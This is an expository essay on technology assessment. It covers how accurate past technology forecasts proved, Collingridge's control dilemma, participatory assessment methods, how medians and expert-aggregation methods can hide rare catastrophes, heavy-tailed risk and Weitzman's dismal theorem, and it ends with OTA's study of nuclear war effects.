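Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. They checked 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Only the method and the time horizon (the number of years between the forecast and the predicted date) made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

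A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the time horizon (the time between the forecast and the predicted date) on either side of the predicted date. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. By this standard, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer-range forecasts did.

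Some of the 86 percent of long-range predictions that failed the test may still have come true, because an event that happened too early or too late also counted as a failure. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts based on expert opinion had the highest share of events that occurred, while quantitative methods were better at predicting the date. An assessor might therefore ask experts what will happen and use trends to estimate when.

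Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. *Futurism's Track Record*, an online essay based on general impressions, instead describes futurists as often too optimistic about timing. A count is normally better evidence than an impression, but Fye and colleagues could count only events that have happened. Their count therefore leaves out predictions that are still unfulfilled, including some of the most over-optimistic ones.

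Kott and Perconti reached a much more favourable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They collected 81 forecasts, nearly all for 2020, from sources written in the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). The average score was 0.76, but it varied a good deal by subject.

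| Subject of forecast | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in direct view | 0.50 |

The top three rows cover information technologies, which averaged 0.87. The rest are mainly about physical effects and averaged 0.65. Albright had found a similar gap between computing and other fields.

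Much of the difference between 0.76 and 14 percent probably comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti gave full marks if, at any time up to 2020, a developed country had a fully tested prototype, a product on sale or an experimental system in use. If a technology predicted in 1996 for 2020 appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as a success, but Fye and colleagues would accept only dates from about 2013 to 2027. The military forecasters were evidently good at judging what would become possible, but we can learn little from their scores about how well they judged the timing.

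Kott and Perconti also left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and did not count technologies that nobody had predicted. They acknowledge that missing a technology is as serious as wrongly predicting one, and that a country could face a "catastrophic surprise" from a technology it missed. A forecaster who made only safe predictions could get a perfect score and still miss the most important development.

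*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covered subjects beyond technology, such as population, energy and the economy. The sample came from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000* and *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome. Researchers were able to verify 435 of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to check. Every forecasting method did better than an uninformed guess, and trend analysis did better than expert opinion. Economic forecasts were the least accurate. All the forecasts were for at least ten years ahead, and those with longer horizons were not significantly less accurate.

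That last result may be partly due to the 30 percent rule, which allows larger errors for longer-range forecasts. A 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level that year was about 370, and it did not reach 380 until about 2005. The forecast was about five years early, but it would still pass because 30 percent of 28 years is more than eight years.

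Luke Muehlhauser commissioned this research to find out how far Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, could trust long-range forecasts, but he was disappointed by how little he could learn from it. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) complains that past forecasters seldom gave probabilities. Getting half of one's predictions right is an excellent result for a forecaster who gave each a 50 percent chance, but a poor one for a forecaster who gave each 90 percent. Many forecasts were also too vague to check, such as one from 1964 that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser was also unconvinced by the comparisons with uninformed guesses, because there is no obvious way to define such a guess for most of these questions.

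### Forecasts of social effects

The best direct comparison between forecasts of new technologies and forecasts of their effects is fairly old. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in that period with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about technical changes.

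Wise found at best a weak link between accuracy and general technical expertise, and no link between accuracy and expertise in the particular subject. This suggests that finding better experts may not help an assessor foresee social effects. The finding is consistent with the military study, where the forecasts came from a novelist and a journalist as well as defence analysts, although Kott and Perconti declined to compare them.

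A technology's effects are harder to predict than its performance, partly because they depend on many people's choices. An engineer can estimate how fast a car will go without knowing where its owner will decide to live. Predictions of effects are also harder to check afterwards. Gotthard Bechmann, a German sociologist who worked on technology assessment, observed that researchers had not managed to separate the effects of technology on jobs and skills from those of the business cycle or the world economy. So even after a technology has spread, people can reasonably disagree about whether a forecast of its effects was correct.

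### The control dilemma

Collingridge (1980) argued in *The social control of technology* that assessments nearly always come too early or too late, a problem known as the control dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can easily change it but does not know enough about its effects to decide how. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how the dilemma works in practice, points out that many effects appear only once people use a technology on a large scale. More early research cannot fully solve that problem.

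One of Collingridge's examples was the motor car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought that the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Dust was a real nuisance, and the authorities could do something about it. The commission could not have foreseen traffic jams, smog and car-dependent suburbs with enough confidence to justify strict controls. By the time these problems were obvious, millions of people needed a car to get to work.

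Collingridge concluded that governments should spend less effort on predicting effects and more on making decisions that they can reverse or correct cheaply. Large scale, long lead times and competition make this difficult. For example, a country that builds ten small power stations one after another can stop after the third if something goes wrong, but a country that builds one enormous station has to finish it or write off the money. However, the small stations may produce more expensive electricity.

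The history of leaded petrol fits the dilemma less neatly. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that many experts at a one-day American hearing in 1925 warned of likely harm to health. Companies had only just begun to market the fuel widely, yet the phase-out did not begin until the 1970s. People ignored the warning while control was still fairly easy, so better foresight would not have been enough.

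### The problem of early warning

In a 1994 essay, which Grunwald and colleagues republished, Bechmann distinguished between detecting a problem and getting people to accept that they must act before the evidence is certain. Experts detected the problem with leaded petrol but failed to get people to accept the need for early action.

Bechmann also described a paradox that makes it hard for assessors to show that their work was worthwhile. If people heed a warning and nothing bad happens, nobody can tell whether the danger was real, but if they ignore it and the harm occurs, the warning has prevented nothing.

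Experts warned that the year 2000 bug would make many computer systems fail when 99 became 00, because programmers had stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent enormous sums on repairs, and little went wrong. Some people took this as proof that the repairs had worked, and others that the experts had exaggerated.

The paradox is a little weaker than Bechmann suggests, because not everyone heeds a warning to the same extent. Some countries did much less than others about the computer bug and also had few serious problems, which is some evidence that part of the spending was unnecessary. Engineers could also test an unrepaired program by setting its clock forward. An assessor has neither kind of evidence if the danger affects the whole world at once and nobody can test it safely.

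The paradox also affects how we should read the accuracy studies. Bechmann pointed out that many forecasters do not want their forecasts to come true, and cited the Club of Rome's work as an example of forecasts meant to change a trend. Two of the 16 documents Mullins used were reports to the Club of Rome. If a government reads a warning about falling food supplies and invests in farming, the forecast may count as a failure even though it had the effect its makers hoped for.

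The same essay describes two related problems. Volker von Prittwitz, a German political scientist, thought that politicians often take a danger most seriously when it is least serious, and so act only after the worst has passed. The economic historian Knut Borchardt observed that people want forecasts most in turbulent times, when forecasts are least reliable because past experience is a poor guide.

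### Does assessment need to predict?

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that technology assessment and risk analysis have both failed to predict the effects of technological choices, so decisions should rest on a systematic study of alternative futures, including some that are merely possible, rather than on predictions. *Dealing with Technological Uncertainty*, a chapter in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology*, also concludes that technology assessment never delivered the predictions people originally wanted from it, but adds that it has helped public debate in many other ways.

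This verdict is too sweeping for forecasts of when new technologies will arrive. Forecasters have done quite well with computers and communications, where they had long trends to extend. The verdict is much more plausible for forecasts of social effects, the main subject of technology assessment. But the evidence against technology assessment itself is weaker than it may seem, because none of the 16 documents that Mullins used, and none of the sources behind the military study, was a report by OTA or a European parliamentary office. Assessors may not score the same as futurists and defence analysts, since they usually consult more people and make fewer bold predictions.

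Defenders of assessment reply that prediction was never its only purpose. A forecast can bring out the assumptions behind a decision so that people can debate them openly. Bechmann valued this, though he warned that comparing forecasts can also increase conflict. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies*, a 2010 National Academies report, accepts that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. Lin (2011), in *Technology Assessment 2.0*, thinks it naive to expect full predictions but argues that continuous evaluation can help people notice and reduce harmful effects.

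This reply has considerable merit, but assessments still need to be accurate. A debate can go badly wrong if an assessor misinforms the people in it. Keeping options open also requires some foresight, because a government cannot avoid every commitment and has to judge which ones will be hard to reverse. The royal commission could have followed Collingridge's advice only if it had suspected that towns would be rebuilt around the car.

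### Approaches that rely less on prediction

Since the 1980s, assessors have developed several approaches that rely less on forecasting. These include trying to influence the people who design a technology, consulting the public, and studying the forecasts themselves.

Constructive technology assessment, which began in the Netherlands, aims to improve a technology while its design can still change. Assessors find out who is developing it and who might use, sell or regulate it. They then write scenarios of how these groups could react to one another, and hold a workshop where the groups discuss the scenarios. Dutch researchers did this for lab-on-a-chip devices, which analyse tiny samples of blood or other fluids. At such a workshop, an engineer might learn that doctors would not trust a test that patients did at home, and could change the device before a company paid for a factory.

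Participatory technology assessment gives members of the public a direct role, and the classic example is the Danish citizens' panels called consensus conferences. The organizers recruit about fifteen people without special knowledge of the subject, who prepare over two weekends and then question experts in public. The first conference, in 1987, was about genetic engineering in industry and agriculture. The citizens' role is to judge which effects matter and which risks are worth taking, rather than to make better forecasts than the experts. If Wise is right that expertise helps forecasters only a little, involving citizens may also reduce accuracy less than one would expect.

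David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz, two American researchers on science policy, proposed real-time technology assessment in 2002. The assessor works alongside scientists throughout a research programme, studies comparable past technologies, follows changes in public opinion, and reports back while the scientists are still making choices. The social scientist Erik Fisher tried a similar method in a nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado. He regularly asked the engineers what they were deciding, what alternatives they had, and what might follow from each. These decisions can be as ordinary as which chemical to use, so the engineers don't have to predict the future of nanotechnology to answer.

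Anticipatory governance combines these activities on a larger scale. Guston directed a centre at Arizona State University that developed scenarios, consulted the public and brought social scientists into laboratories. The centre designed its scenarios to prepare people for different futures, without picking the most likely one. In 2008, it helped organize a forum on human enhancement, the use of technology to improve people's physical or mental abilities. Citizen panels at six US sites discussed the subject with experts and wrote recommendations.

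Vision assessment studies the claims people make about a technology rather than the technology itself. Frey, Dobroc and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Assessment*, explain that the approach grew largely out of debates about nanotechnology around the turn of the century. Some enthusiasts and critics imagined tiny robots that could copy themselves. These ideas were too vague and futuristic for assessors to check against existing knowledge, but they influenced how people discussed the field's opportunities and risks, which in turn affected its funding and public acceptance. The ideas had this influence even when the people involved did not literally believe in the robots.

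An assessor using this method first works out what a vision assumes is technically possible and desirable, then studies who uses the vision, for what purpose and with what results. Researchers at the Karlsruhe institute did this in field trials of smart grids, electricity networks that use digital control to match supply and demand. The engineers, companies and other participants had very different skills and interests. Frey and colleagues report that a shared picture of the future network helped the participants work together and identify obstacles, although nobody had designed it as a planning tool.

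An assessor who uses this method may explain very well why a claim is popular but never find out whether it is true. Frey and colleagues agree that assessors must check whether visionary promises are realistic, but think this check cannot reveal how the promises affect society. They also admit that assessors help shape the visions they study. Dismissing a vision in an official report can reduce its support, while taking it seriously can make it more respectable.

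### Effects on decisions

There is little firm evidence that any of these approaches leads to better decisions. The 1987 Danish conference is one of the more promising cases, because parliament later excluded genetically modified animals from a national biotechnology research programme, as the panel had wanted. But many Danes already disliked the idea, so parliament might have made the same choice without the panel. Bechmann's paradox applies too, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the assessment.

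Lin, writing about American experience up to 2011, concluded that technology assessment and environmental impact assessment had generally achieved neither effective assessment nor meaningful public participation, and that the impact of newer efforts was uncertain. He wanted stronger measures, such as national referendums on technologies or a requirement that developers put up money in advance against uncertain harms. These would give an assessment consequences that a committee could not ignore.

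For *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government*, Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta (2016) interviewed staff at American agencies, including GAO and the Central Intelligence Agency. The staff felt they needed help following existing technologies more than they needed forecasts of future ones. Analysts had more information than they could read, and some technologies were developing too fast for them to keep up. Many also distrusted automated forecasting tools and insisted that a person interpret the output before it reached a decision-maker.

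This gives some support for having assessors work alongside researchers, where they can report on what laboratories are doing now, but it does not show that their reports change anything. To find out, someone would have to compare similar research programmes with and without an assessor, and record in advance which decisions the assessor hoped to influence.

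## Why can a study of typical outcomes miss a rare catastrophe?

An assessor could describe a technology's usual effects perfectly and still overlook a disaster that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. Critics argue that the methods of technology assessment encourage this mistake. Assessments describe likely effects, they say, and a rare catastrophe hardly changes which effects are likely, so assessors leave it out even when it accounts for most of the expected harm.

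A study that describes only likely effects can miss a rare catastrophe because it is unlikely. But the claim that technology assessments describe only likely effects is at best half true. Whether an assessment leaves out a rare catastrophe depends on how assessors select and summarize their findings.

### Do assessments cover only likely effects?

The 1972 Act gives the charge some support. Congress used the word "probable" in the Act's long title, its statement of OTA's basic function, and the office's first listed duty, to identify "existing or probable impacts". But Congress also complained in the Act that it lacked information about the "potential impact" of technology, and it wanted policymakers to anticipate the consequences "to the fullest extent possible". Congress did not tell OTA to ignore effects below any particular probability, so a committee chair could have asked about a one-in-a-million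 disaster.

Joseph Coates's 1976 definition of technology assessment, which the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) quotes, is broader. It covers effects that "may occur", including improbable ones, although Coates did not single them out.

GAO's handbook also offers advice that would lead a team to look well beyond the likely case, but following it is optional. The handbook's sample questions cover a technology's "expected or realized benefits" and its "unintended consequences". When the effects of a policy are uncertain, GAO suggests giving low, middle and high estimates, or describing a best, likely and worst case. It also lists decision analysis, which compares options by weighing the probabilities of events against the size of their effects. But GAO does not explain how unlikely an outcome can be and still count as the worst case. For a new medical implant, one team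 might imagine a product recall and another might imagine thousands of deaths.

Some published assessments do examine extremes. GAO's climate engineering study listed unlikely events with very large effects but gave them no probabilities. In 2018 the agency assessed ways to protect the electricity grid from solar storms, which are rare and could be very damaging, but are a natural hazard rather than a risk from a new technology.

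Nobody seems to have counted how many assessments cover extreme outcomes. The closest thing to a count is a review GAO did of 20 of its own assessments when preparing the handbook. GAO recorded each study's purpose and methods and whether it discussed policy options, but not the severity or likelihood of the effects it considered. The criticism that assessments can miss rare catastrophes is therefore based on official texts and on reasoning about the methods, and we do not know how often assessors make this mistake.

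The related field of regulation offers more direct evidence of neglect. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) pointed out that some of the climate models behind the US government's estimate of the cost of carbon emissions left out extreme outcomes, and that no public cost-benefit assessment of a regulation had tried to put a value on mitigating pandemics or preventing bioterrorism. But regulators, unlike technology assessors, have to justify particular rules, so this is only indirect evidence about technology assessment.

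### How a catastrophe disappears from the median

Suppose a technology brings a gain of 1 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and a loss of 10,000 in the remaining case. The median outcome is a gain of 1. The expected value is a loss of about 9:

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−10,000) = −9.001

Someone who looked only at the typical outcome would approve this technology, but would reject it after looking at the average. If the disaster were a thousand times worse, the average loss would rise to about 10,000, but the median outcome would still be a gain of 1.

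Adding a possible catastrophe moves the median slightly if the other outcomes vary. If the catastrophe has probability *p* and is worse than every other outcome, the new median is the outcome that was previously at percentile 50 ÷ (1 − *p*), counting from best to worst. A one-in-a-thousand catastrophe therefore moves the median from the 50th percentile to the 50.05th, which no assessor would notice. Even a 10 percent chance of catastrophe moves it only to about the 56th percentile.

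Many hazards have no clear line between ordinary harm and catastrophe. Analysts often model losses from these hazards with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. If the logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the median loss is exp(μ) and the mean loss is exp(μ + σ²/2). The mean is therefore exp(σ²/2) times the median, a ratio that grows very quickly as σ rises.

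| σ | About two-thirds of losses are within this factor of the median | Mean ÷ median | Share of expected loss from the worst 5% of cases | Share from the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 64% | 37% |
| 3 | 20 | 90 | 91% | 75% |

A σ of 3 means that about two-thirds of possible losses lie between a twentieth of the median and twenty times the median. That range is wide, but not absurd for a technology that nobody has used. An assessor might publish a range from the 5th percentile to the 95th and call the top of it the worst case. Cases above that published range would account for 91 percent of the expected loss, even though readers would probably consider the range cautious.

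Rare catastrophes do not always account for much of a technology's average harm. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (Hansson 2005) quotes a 1985 estimate for nuclear reactors. The worst meltdown that analysts normally considered would kill 50,000 people and had a probability of one in 100 million per reactor per year. That is an average of 0.0005 deaths per reactor per year, about 2 percent of the average harm from reactor accidents. If those figures were right, an assessor who concentrated on smaller accidents would have missed very little of the average harm.

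A probability can look negligible even when the expected harm is large. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven, in New York, physicists considered whether it could create a hypothetical kind of matter that would consume the Earth. One group calculated that the chance over the machine's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent (2003) noted in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that with about six billion people alive, this bound still allowed for 120 expected deaths. Another group's most cautious bound, 1 in 100,000, allowed for 60,000.

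The figures, including the 120 deaths, were upper limits based on the survival of stars and the Moon, not predictions. Physicists also had theoretical reasons to think the disaster was impossible. Kent objected that some of them had presented the limits as reassuring by themselves, when few people would call an experiment safe if they knew only that it would kill no more than 120 people on average.

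### The median outcome and the median expert

Assessors use medians in two ways, and only the median outcome necessarily leaves out a rare catastrophe. It is the midpoint of a single distribution of possible effects. The median expert is the one whose answer falls in the middle when an assessor ranks several experts' answers, and that expert may well give a catastrophe a substantial probability.

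In a 2012 survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers how a machine that could do most human jobs would affect humanity, and 29 replied. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) reports that the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that the effect would be extremely good, 40 percent that it would be good on balance, 19 percent neutral, 13 percent bad on balance, and 8 percent extremely bad, meaning an existential catastrophe. The total, counted from the best outcome down, passes 50 percent at "good on balance", so that is the median outcome. An assessor who reported only the median outcome would have left out the 8 percent chance of existential catastrophe.

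The median estimate can also hide a minority of experts who are much more worried than the rest. Suppose an assessor asks 20 experts for the probability of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people. Fifteen answer 0.01 percent, three answer 1 percent, and two answer 10 percent. The assessor could combine these answers in several ways.

| Method | Combined probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
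| Median | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| Geometric mean (average of the logarithms) | 0.04% | 40,000 |
| Ordinary mean | 1.2% | 1.2 million |

The highest figure is more than a hundred times the lowest, even though the experts' answers are the same in every row. A reader who sees only one figure cannot tell how much of it is due to the method.

The ordinary mean is the right choice if the experts hold different theories and the assessor thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. There is then a 10 percent chance that the probability is 10 percent, which alone adds one percentage point to the overall probability. For the overall probability to be as low as 0.01 percent, the assessor would have to be at least 99.9 percent sure that the two most worried experts were wrong.

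The case for using the median is that experts make mistakes. If one of the 15 unworried experts misread the question and answered 100 percent, the mean would jump from 1.2 to 6.2 percent, but the median would not change. Someone who wanted to stop the technology, or to get funding for research into its dangers, could deliberately have the same effect. Two experts already account for 86 percent of the sum used to calculate the mean. GAO similarly lists "extreme responses skewing analysis" among the limitations of interviews when a study covers few cases.

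Which method is better depends on why the experts disagree, and their estimates alone don't show why. Two biologists who have worked with a dangerous virus may know something that the other 18 experts do not, or they may have spent so long thinking about accidents that they overestimate the risk. An assessor should at least publish all the answers and find out the outliers' reasons.

In a Delphi survey, experts revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's answers. The organizer would report a median of 0.01 percent and ask the five more worried experts to explain their estimates. If their reasons persuaded six of the others to move up to 1 percent, the median would also rise to 1 percent, which is how the method is meant to work.

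But the same feedback can also move outlying estimates toward the rest. An expert who learns that most colleagues gave a figure a thousand times lower may doubt a good argument, or may not want to keep defending it. If the two experts at 10 percent lowered their estimates to 1 percent, the mean would fall from about 1.2 to 0.26 percent. The median would stay the same, so a reader who saw only the medians would not notice the change.

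Organizers may also welcome this convergence. GAO lists finding areas of consensus as a benefit of methods like Delphi. That makes sense if Congress wants to know what experts agree on, but often only a few people worry about a rare catastrophe at first. Organizers can reduce the risk of losing those concerns by keeping the first-round answers and asking everyone who changed their answer whether an argument had persuaded them.

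### How extremes disappear earlier in a study

An assessor can combine expert opinions perfectly and still miss a catastrophe that nobody asked about. Assessors have to leave out most of what could conceivably happen, and one way they decide what to include is by judging what is plausible. In 2009, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence brought together about 20 leading researchers to discuss the social effects of their field. One group considered radical long-term outcomes, such as people losing control of intelligent machines. Its members were sceptical of these outcomes, and suggested telling the public that they were unlikely and turning attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

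Beckstead and Ord object that the panel did not explain its scepticism and included none of the people who were worried. The panel may have had good reasons, but unless it states them, a later assessor cannot check whether they still apply. The panel also asked for more work on verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems, so it did not simply dismiss the subject.

Assessors need plausibility filters. In 1969, the journal *Nature* printed a letter warning that a newly reported substance called polywater might spread, replace all the natural water on Earth and end life. Hansson points out that if scientists had heeded the warning, they would not have tried to repeat the experiments and might never have found out that polywater does not exist. But a filter may also remove a real danger, especially one unlike anything that has happened before.

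American regulators sometimes round low probabilities down to zero. According to Phillips-Robins, the Supreme Court has allowed agencies to do this for small and uncertain risks of disaster in some circumstances. Rounding saves work when the harm is limited, but if the harm is very large, it can leave most of the expected loss out of the estimate, as in the example with a loss of 10,000.

A short time horizon can have a similar effect. If a technology has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance is about 0.5 percent over five years but 9.5 percent over a century. An assessor who looks only five years ahead therefore counts about a twentieth of the century's risk. A short horizon is reasonable to the extent that distant forecasts are less reliable and the government may have time to change course, but not if the technology will be hard to withdraw once people depend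 on it.

Clients affect the choice too. GAO tells its teams to check whether a study's design will meet the needs of Congress and other policymakers and produce results in time. A committee that must vote on a budget in the spring will probably want to know about costs, jobs and patents. Politicians may not ask about catastrophes, for two reasons Phillips-Robins mentions: voters seldom reward them for spending money now to prevent a disaster in fifty years, and the benefits of preventing a worldwide disaster go mostly to people who did not pay for it.

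GAO can start studies without a request from Congress, as OTA could. But an office that spent years studying disasters no committee had asked about might find it harder to defend its budget. The Congressional Research Service records that OTA already had critics who thought it served too narrow a constituency in Congress.

### What expected value leaves out

The obvious remedy is to report expected values as well as medians. This would have caught the catastrophe in all the invented examples so far, and GAO's list of methods already includes two that can do it, decision analysis and benefit-cost analysis. In general, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out, if an event E is the only source of loss, the expected loss is

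E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E]

where P(E) is the probability of the event and E[L | E] is the average loss if it happens. The formula forces an assessor to consider severity as well as probability. It does not supply either number.

People also disagree about whether expected value is the right thing to minimize. Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people with a 1 in 10 chance of killing 10. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but supporters of a precautionary approach would give priority to preventing the larger accident. One reason might be that a town can recover from ten deaths more easily than from a thousand. Like cost-benefit analysis, expected value does not reflect who bears the risk.

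Discounting shrinks losses in the distant future even more than it shrinks the cost of fifty years of spraying. At 7 percent, a loss of $1 trillion in a hundred years counts as about $1.2 billion today. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a rate of zero in its main calculation, on the grounds that every generation counts equally, and then tests other rates. Using a zero rate for that reason is a defensible moral position, but an assessor can't derive it from studying the technology.

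Very large stakes cause a further problem, which philosophers call fanaticism. The American judge Richard Posner estimated that human extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. At that figure, a programme that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth $600 million. With a higher figure, an even more doubtful programme could take priority over one almost certain to save thousands of lives from air pollution.

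This reasoning is surprisingly hard to reject. Phillips-Robins asks us to compare saving one life for certain with a 99.999 percent chance of saving a million. Nearly everyone would choose the second option. Suppose someone keeps offering such trades, each with a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more lives. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after a million of them, the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 22,000. Anyone who dislikes this result has to say which trade they would have refused.

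A partial answer is to be more sceptical of larger claims. An analyst who reports that a regulation would save ten lives may well be right, but one who reports ten billion has probably made a mistake. In some statistical models, the expected value of a programme falls as the claimed benefit rises, because the claim's credibility falls faster than the benefit grows. Scepticism should apply to reassuring figures too. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that a risk estimate is only the probability of disaster assuming that the main argument behind it is correct.

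Beckstead and Ord believe that even an extremely small risk of extinction can have an unacceptably large expected harm, but they ask for precautions only against risks that are scientifically plausible enough. So they also have to screen risks for plausibility, although they would presumably include more of them than the 2009 panel did.

### Heavy tails

Expected value is also unreliable when a distribution has a heavy tail (or fat tail), meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get larger. Changes in share prices have a heavy tail, whereas human height does not. The average American man is 5 feet 9 inches tall, and the tallest person on record was 8 feet 11 inches. If monthly changes in the American stock market followed a bell curve, the largest rise between 1871 and 2021 would have been about 16 percent, according to Phillips-Robins, but it was 50.3 percent.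 The death tolls of pandemics and wars also have heavy tails, and a few of the worst events account for most of the deaths.

A hypothetical hazard always kills at least 1,000 people, and the probability that it kills more than *x* people is 1,000 ÷ *x*, so exceeding a toll ten times higher is a tenth as likely. The median is 2,000 deaths. Each tenfold range of tolls, such as 1,000 to 10,000 or 10,000 to 100,000, adds about 2,300 deaths to the expected value. Because these ranges continue without end, the expected value is infinite.

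A death toll cannot exceed the world's population. If the toll is limited to a million, the expected value is about 7,900 deaths, and if the limit is eight billion, it is about 16,900. The limit matters far more if the tail is heavier. When a toll ten times higher is about a third as likely, the expected value is about 62,000 deaths with the lower limit and 5.7 million with the higher one, although the median is 4,000 with either limit. Past events may help little in choosing between such distributions, because so few of them were extreme.

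Climate change is the best-known practical example. Scientists estimate a 90 percent probability that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would cause 2 to 5°C of warming, which leaves about 5 percent for anything higher. If the distribution is a bell curve, warming is unlikely to exceed 6°C, but if it has a heavy tail, the chance of exceeding 10°C could be more than 1 percent. The likely range is the same for both distributions, so an assessment of typical warming would be the same too.

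### Weitzman's dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

The economist Martin Weitzman thought that heavy tails could make ordinary cost-benefit analysis break down altogether. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that heavy tails arise naturally when we are unsure how a system works. Suppose we know that warming follows a bell curve but have to estimate the curve's width from limited data. The curve may be wider than we think, so we average over all the widths it could have, and the resulting distribution has a heavier tail than any of the bell curves that went into it. More data reduces the problem but does not remove it.

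The argument also relies on economists' usual assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor society than to a rich one. In a common formula, its value is proportional to 1 ÷ C^η, where C is consumption and η measures how averse society is to risk. If η is 2 and consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, an extra dollar becomes a hundred times as valuable. The table combines this formula with invented probabilities that fall slowly.

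| Consumption falls to | Probability | Value of an extra dollar (now = 1) | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of today's level | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Each disaster is ten times less likely than the one above it but contributes ten times more to the total, so the total grows without limit as we add rows. It would then be worth giving up almost everything we have now to secure a little extra consumption in the worst cases, a result known as the dismal theorem. If the probability instead fell a thousandfold from one row to the next, the contributions would be 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the total would approach about 1.1. The theorem therefore depends on how fast the probabilities fall compared with how fast the harm grows.

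William Nordhaus (2009), a Yale economist who built some of the first economic models of climate change, agreed in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions. But he found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. One of his objections, as Bailey reports in *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk*, was that Weitzman assumes societies are so averse to risk that they would spend unlimited amounts to avoid a disaster.

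Nordhaus makes the stronger argument about infinity. People accept a small risk of death every time they drive to a shop, so they evidently do not treat their own deaths as infinitely bad. It would be strange for a government to treat the collapse of consumption that way. Once we put a limit on how bad the worst outcome can be, the expected loss is finite and cost-benefit analysis works again.

But the answer now depends on the limit. In the table above, the total is 1 if we stop at the first row, 11 at the second and 111 at the third. Phillips-Robins considers a limit better than giving up on the calculation, but admits that any choice of limit is arbitrary. So Weitzman's practical worry remains even when the total is finite. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-tailed uncertainty in the economics of catastrophic climate change*, found it peculiar that standard cost-benefit analyses of climate change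 seemed unaffected by extreme possibilities. If a model's results hardly change when its users add a small chance of disaster, the users should check whether the model can represent a disaster at all.

Researchers still disagree about how far to trust such calculations. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* cites one group that considers expected-value analysis insufficient for climate catastrophes, and another that thinks standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on catastrophic risks in general. Phillips-Robins would have agencies start with the numbers, but also make a convincing case in words for any policy justified by a tiny probability of an enormous loss. An assessor could also repeat the calculation with several assumptions about the distribution's tail and several limits on the worst loss. If the preferred policy is the same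 each time, uncertainty about the true distribution matters much less.

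## Which assessments have studied catastrophes?

Assessors have studied several catastrophes in detail, including nuclear war, pandemics and the eruption of a supervolcano, so the charge that they neglect such events is too broad. But most of them assumed that the disaster happens and worked out its consequences, without addressing the hardest question, which is how likely it is. The expected loss from a disaster is P(E) × E[L | E], its probability times the expected loss if it happens, and they estimated only the second factor.

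### Nuclear war and the spread of weapons

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment what a nuclear war would do to civilians in the United States and the Soviet Union. The office responded with *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979). According to Physics Today's *An assessment of the effects of nuclear war*, the senators wanted the study as background for their deliberations on SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons.

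The assessors imagined four attacks and examined each as both a Soviet attack on the United States and an American attack on the Soviet Union.

| Assumed attack | Immediate deaths |
|---|---|
| One large weapon or ten small ones on a city (Detroit or Leningrad) | 220,000 to 2.5 million, depending on the weapons and conditions |
| Ten missiles on oil refineries | About 5 million Americans, or about 1 million Soviet citizens |
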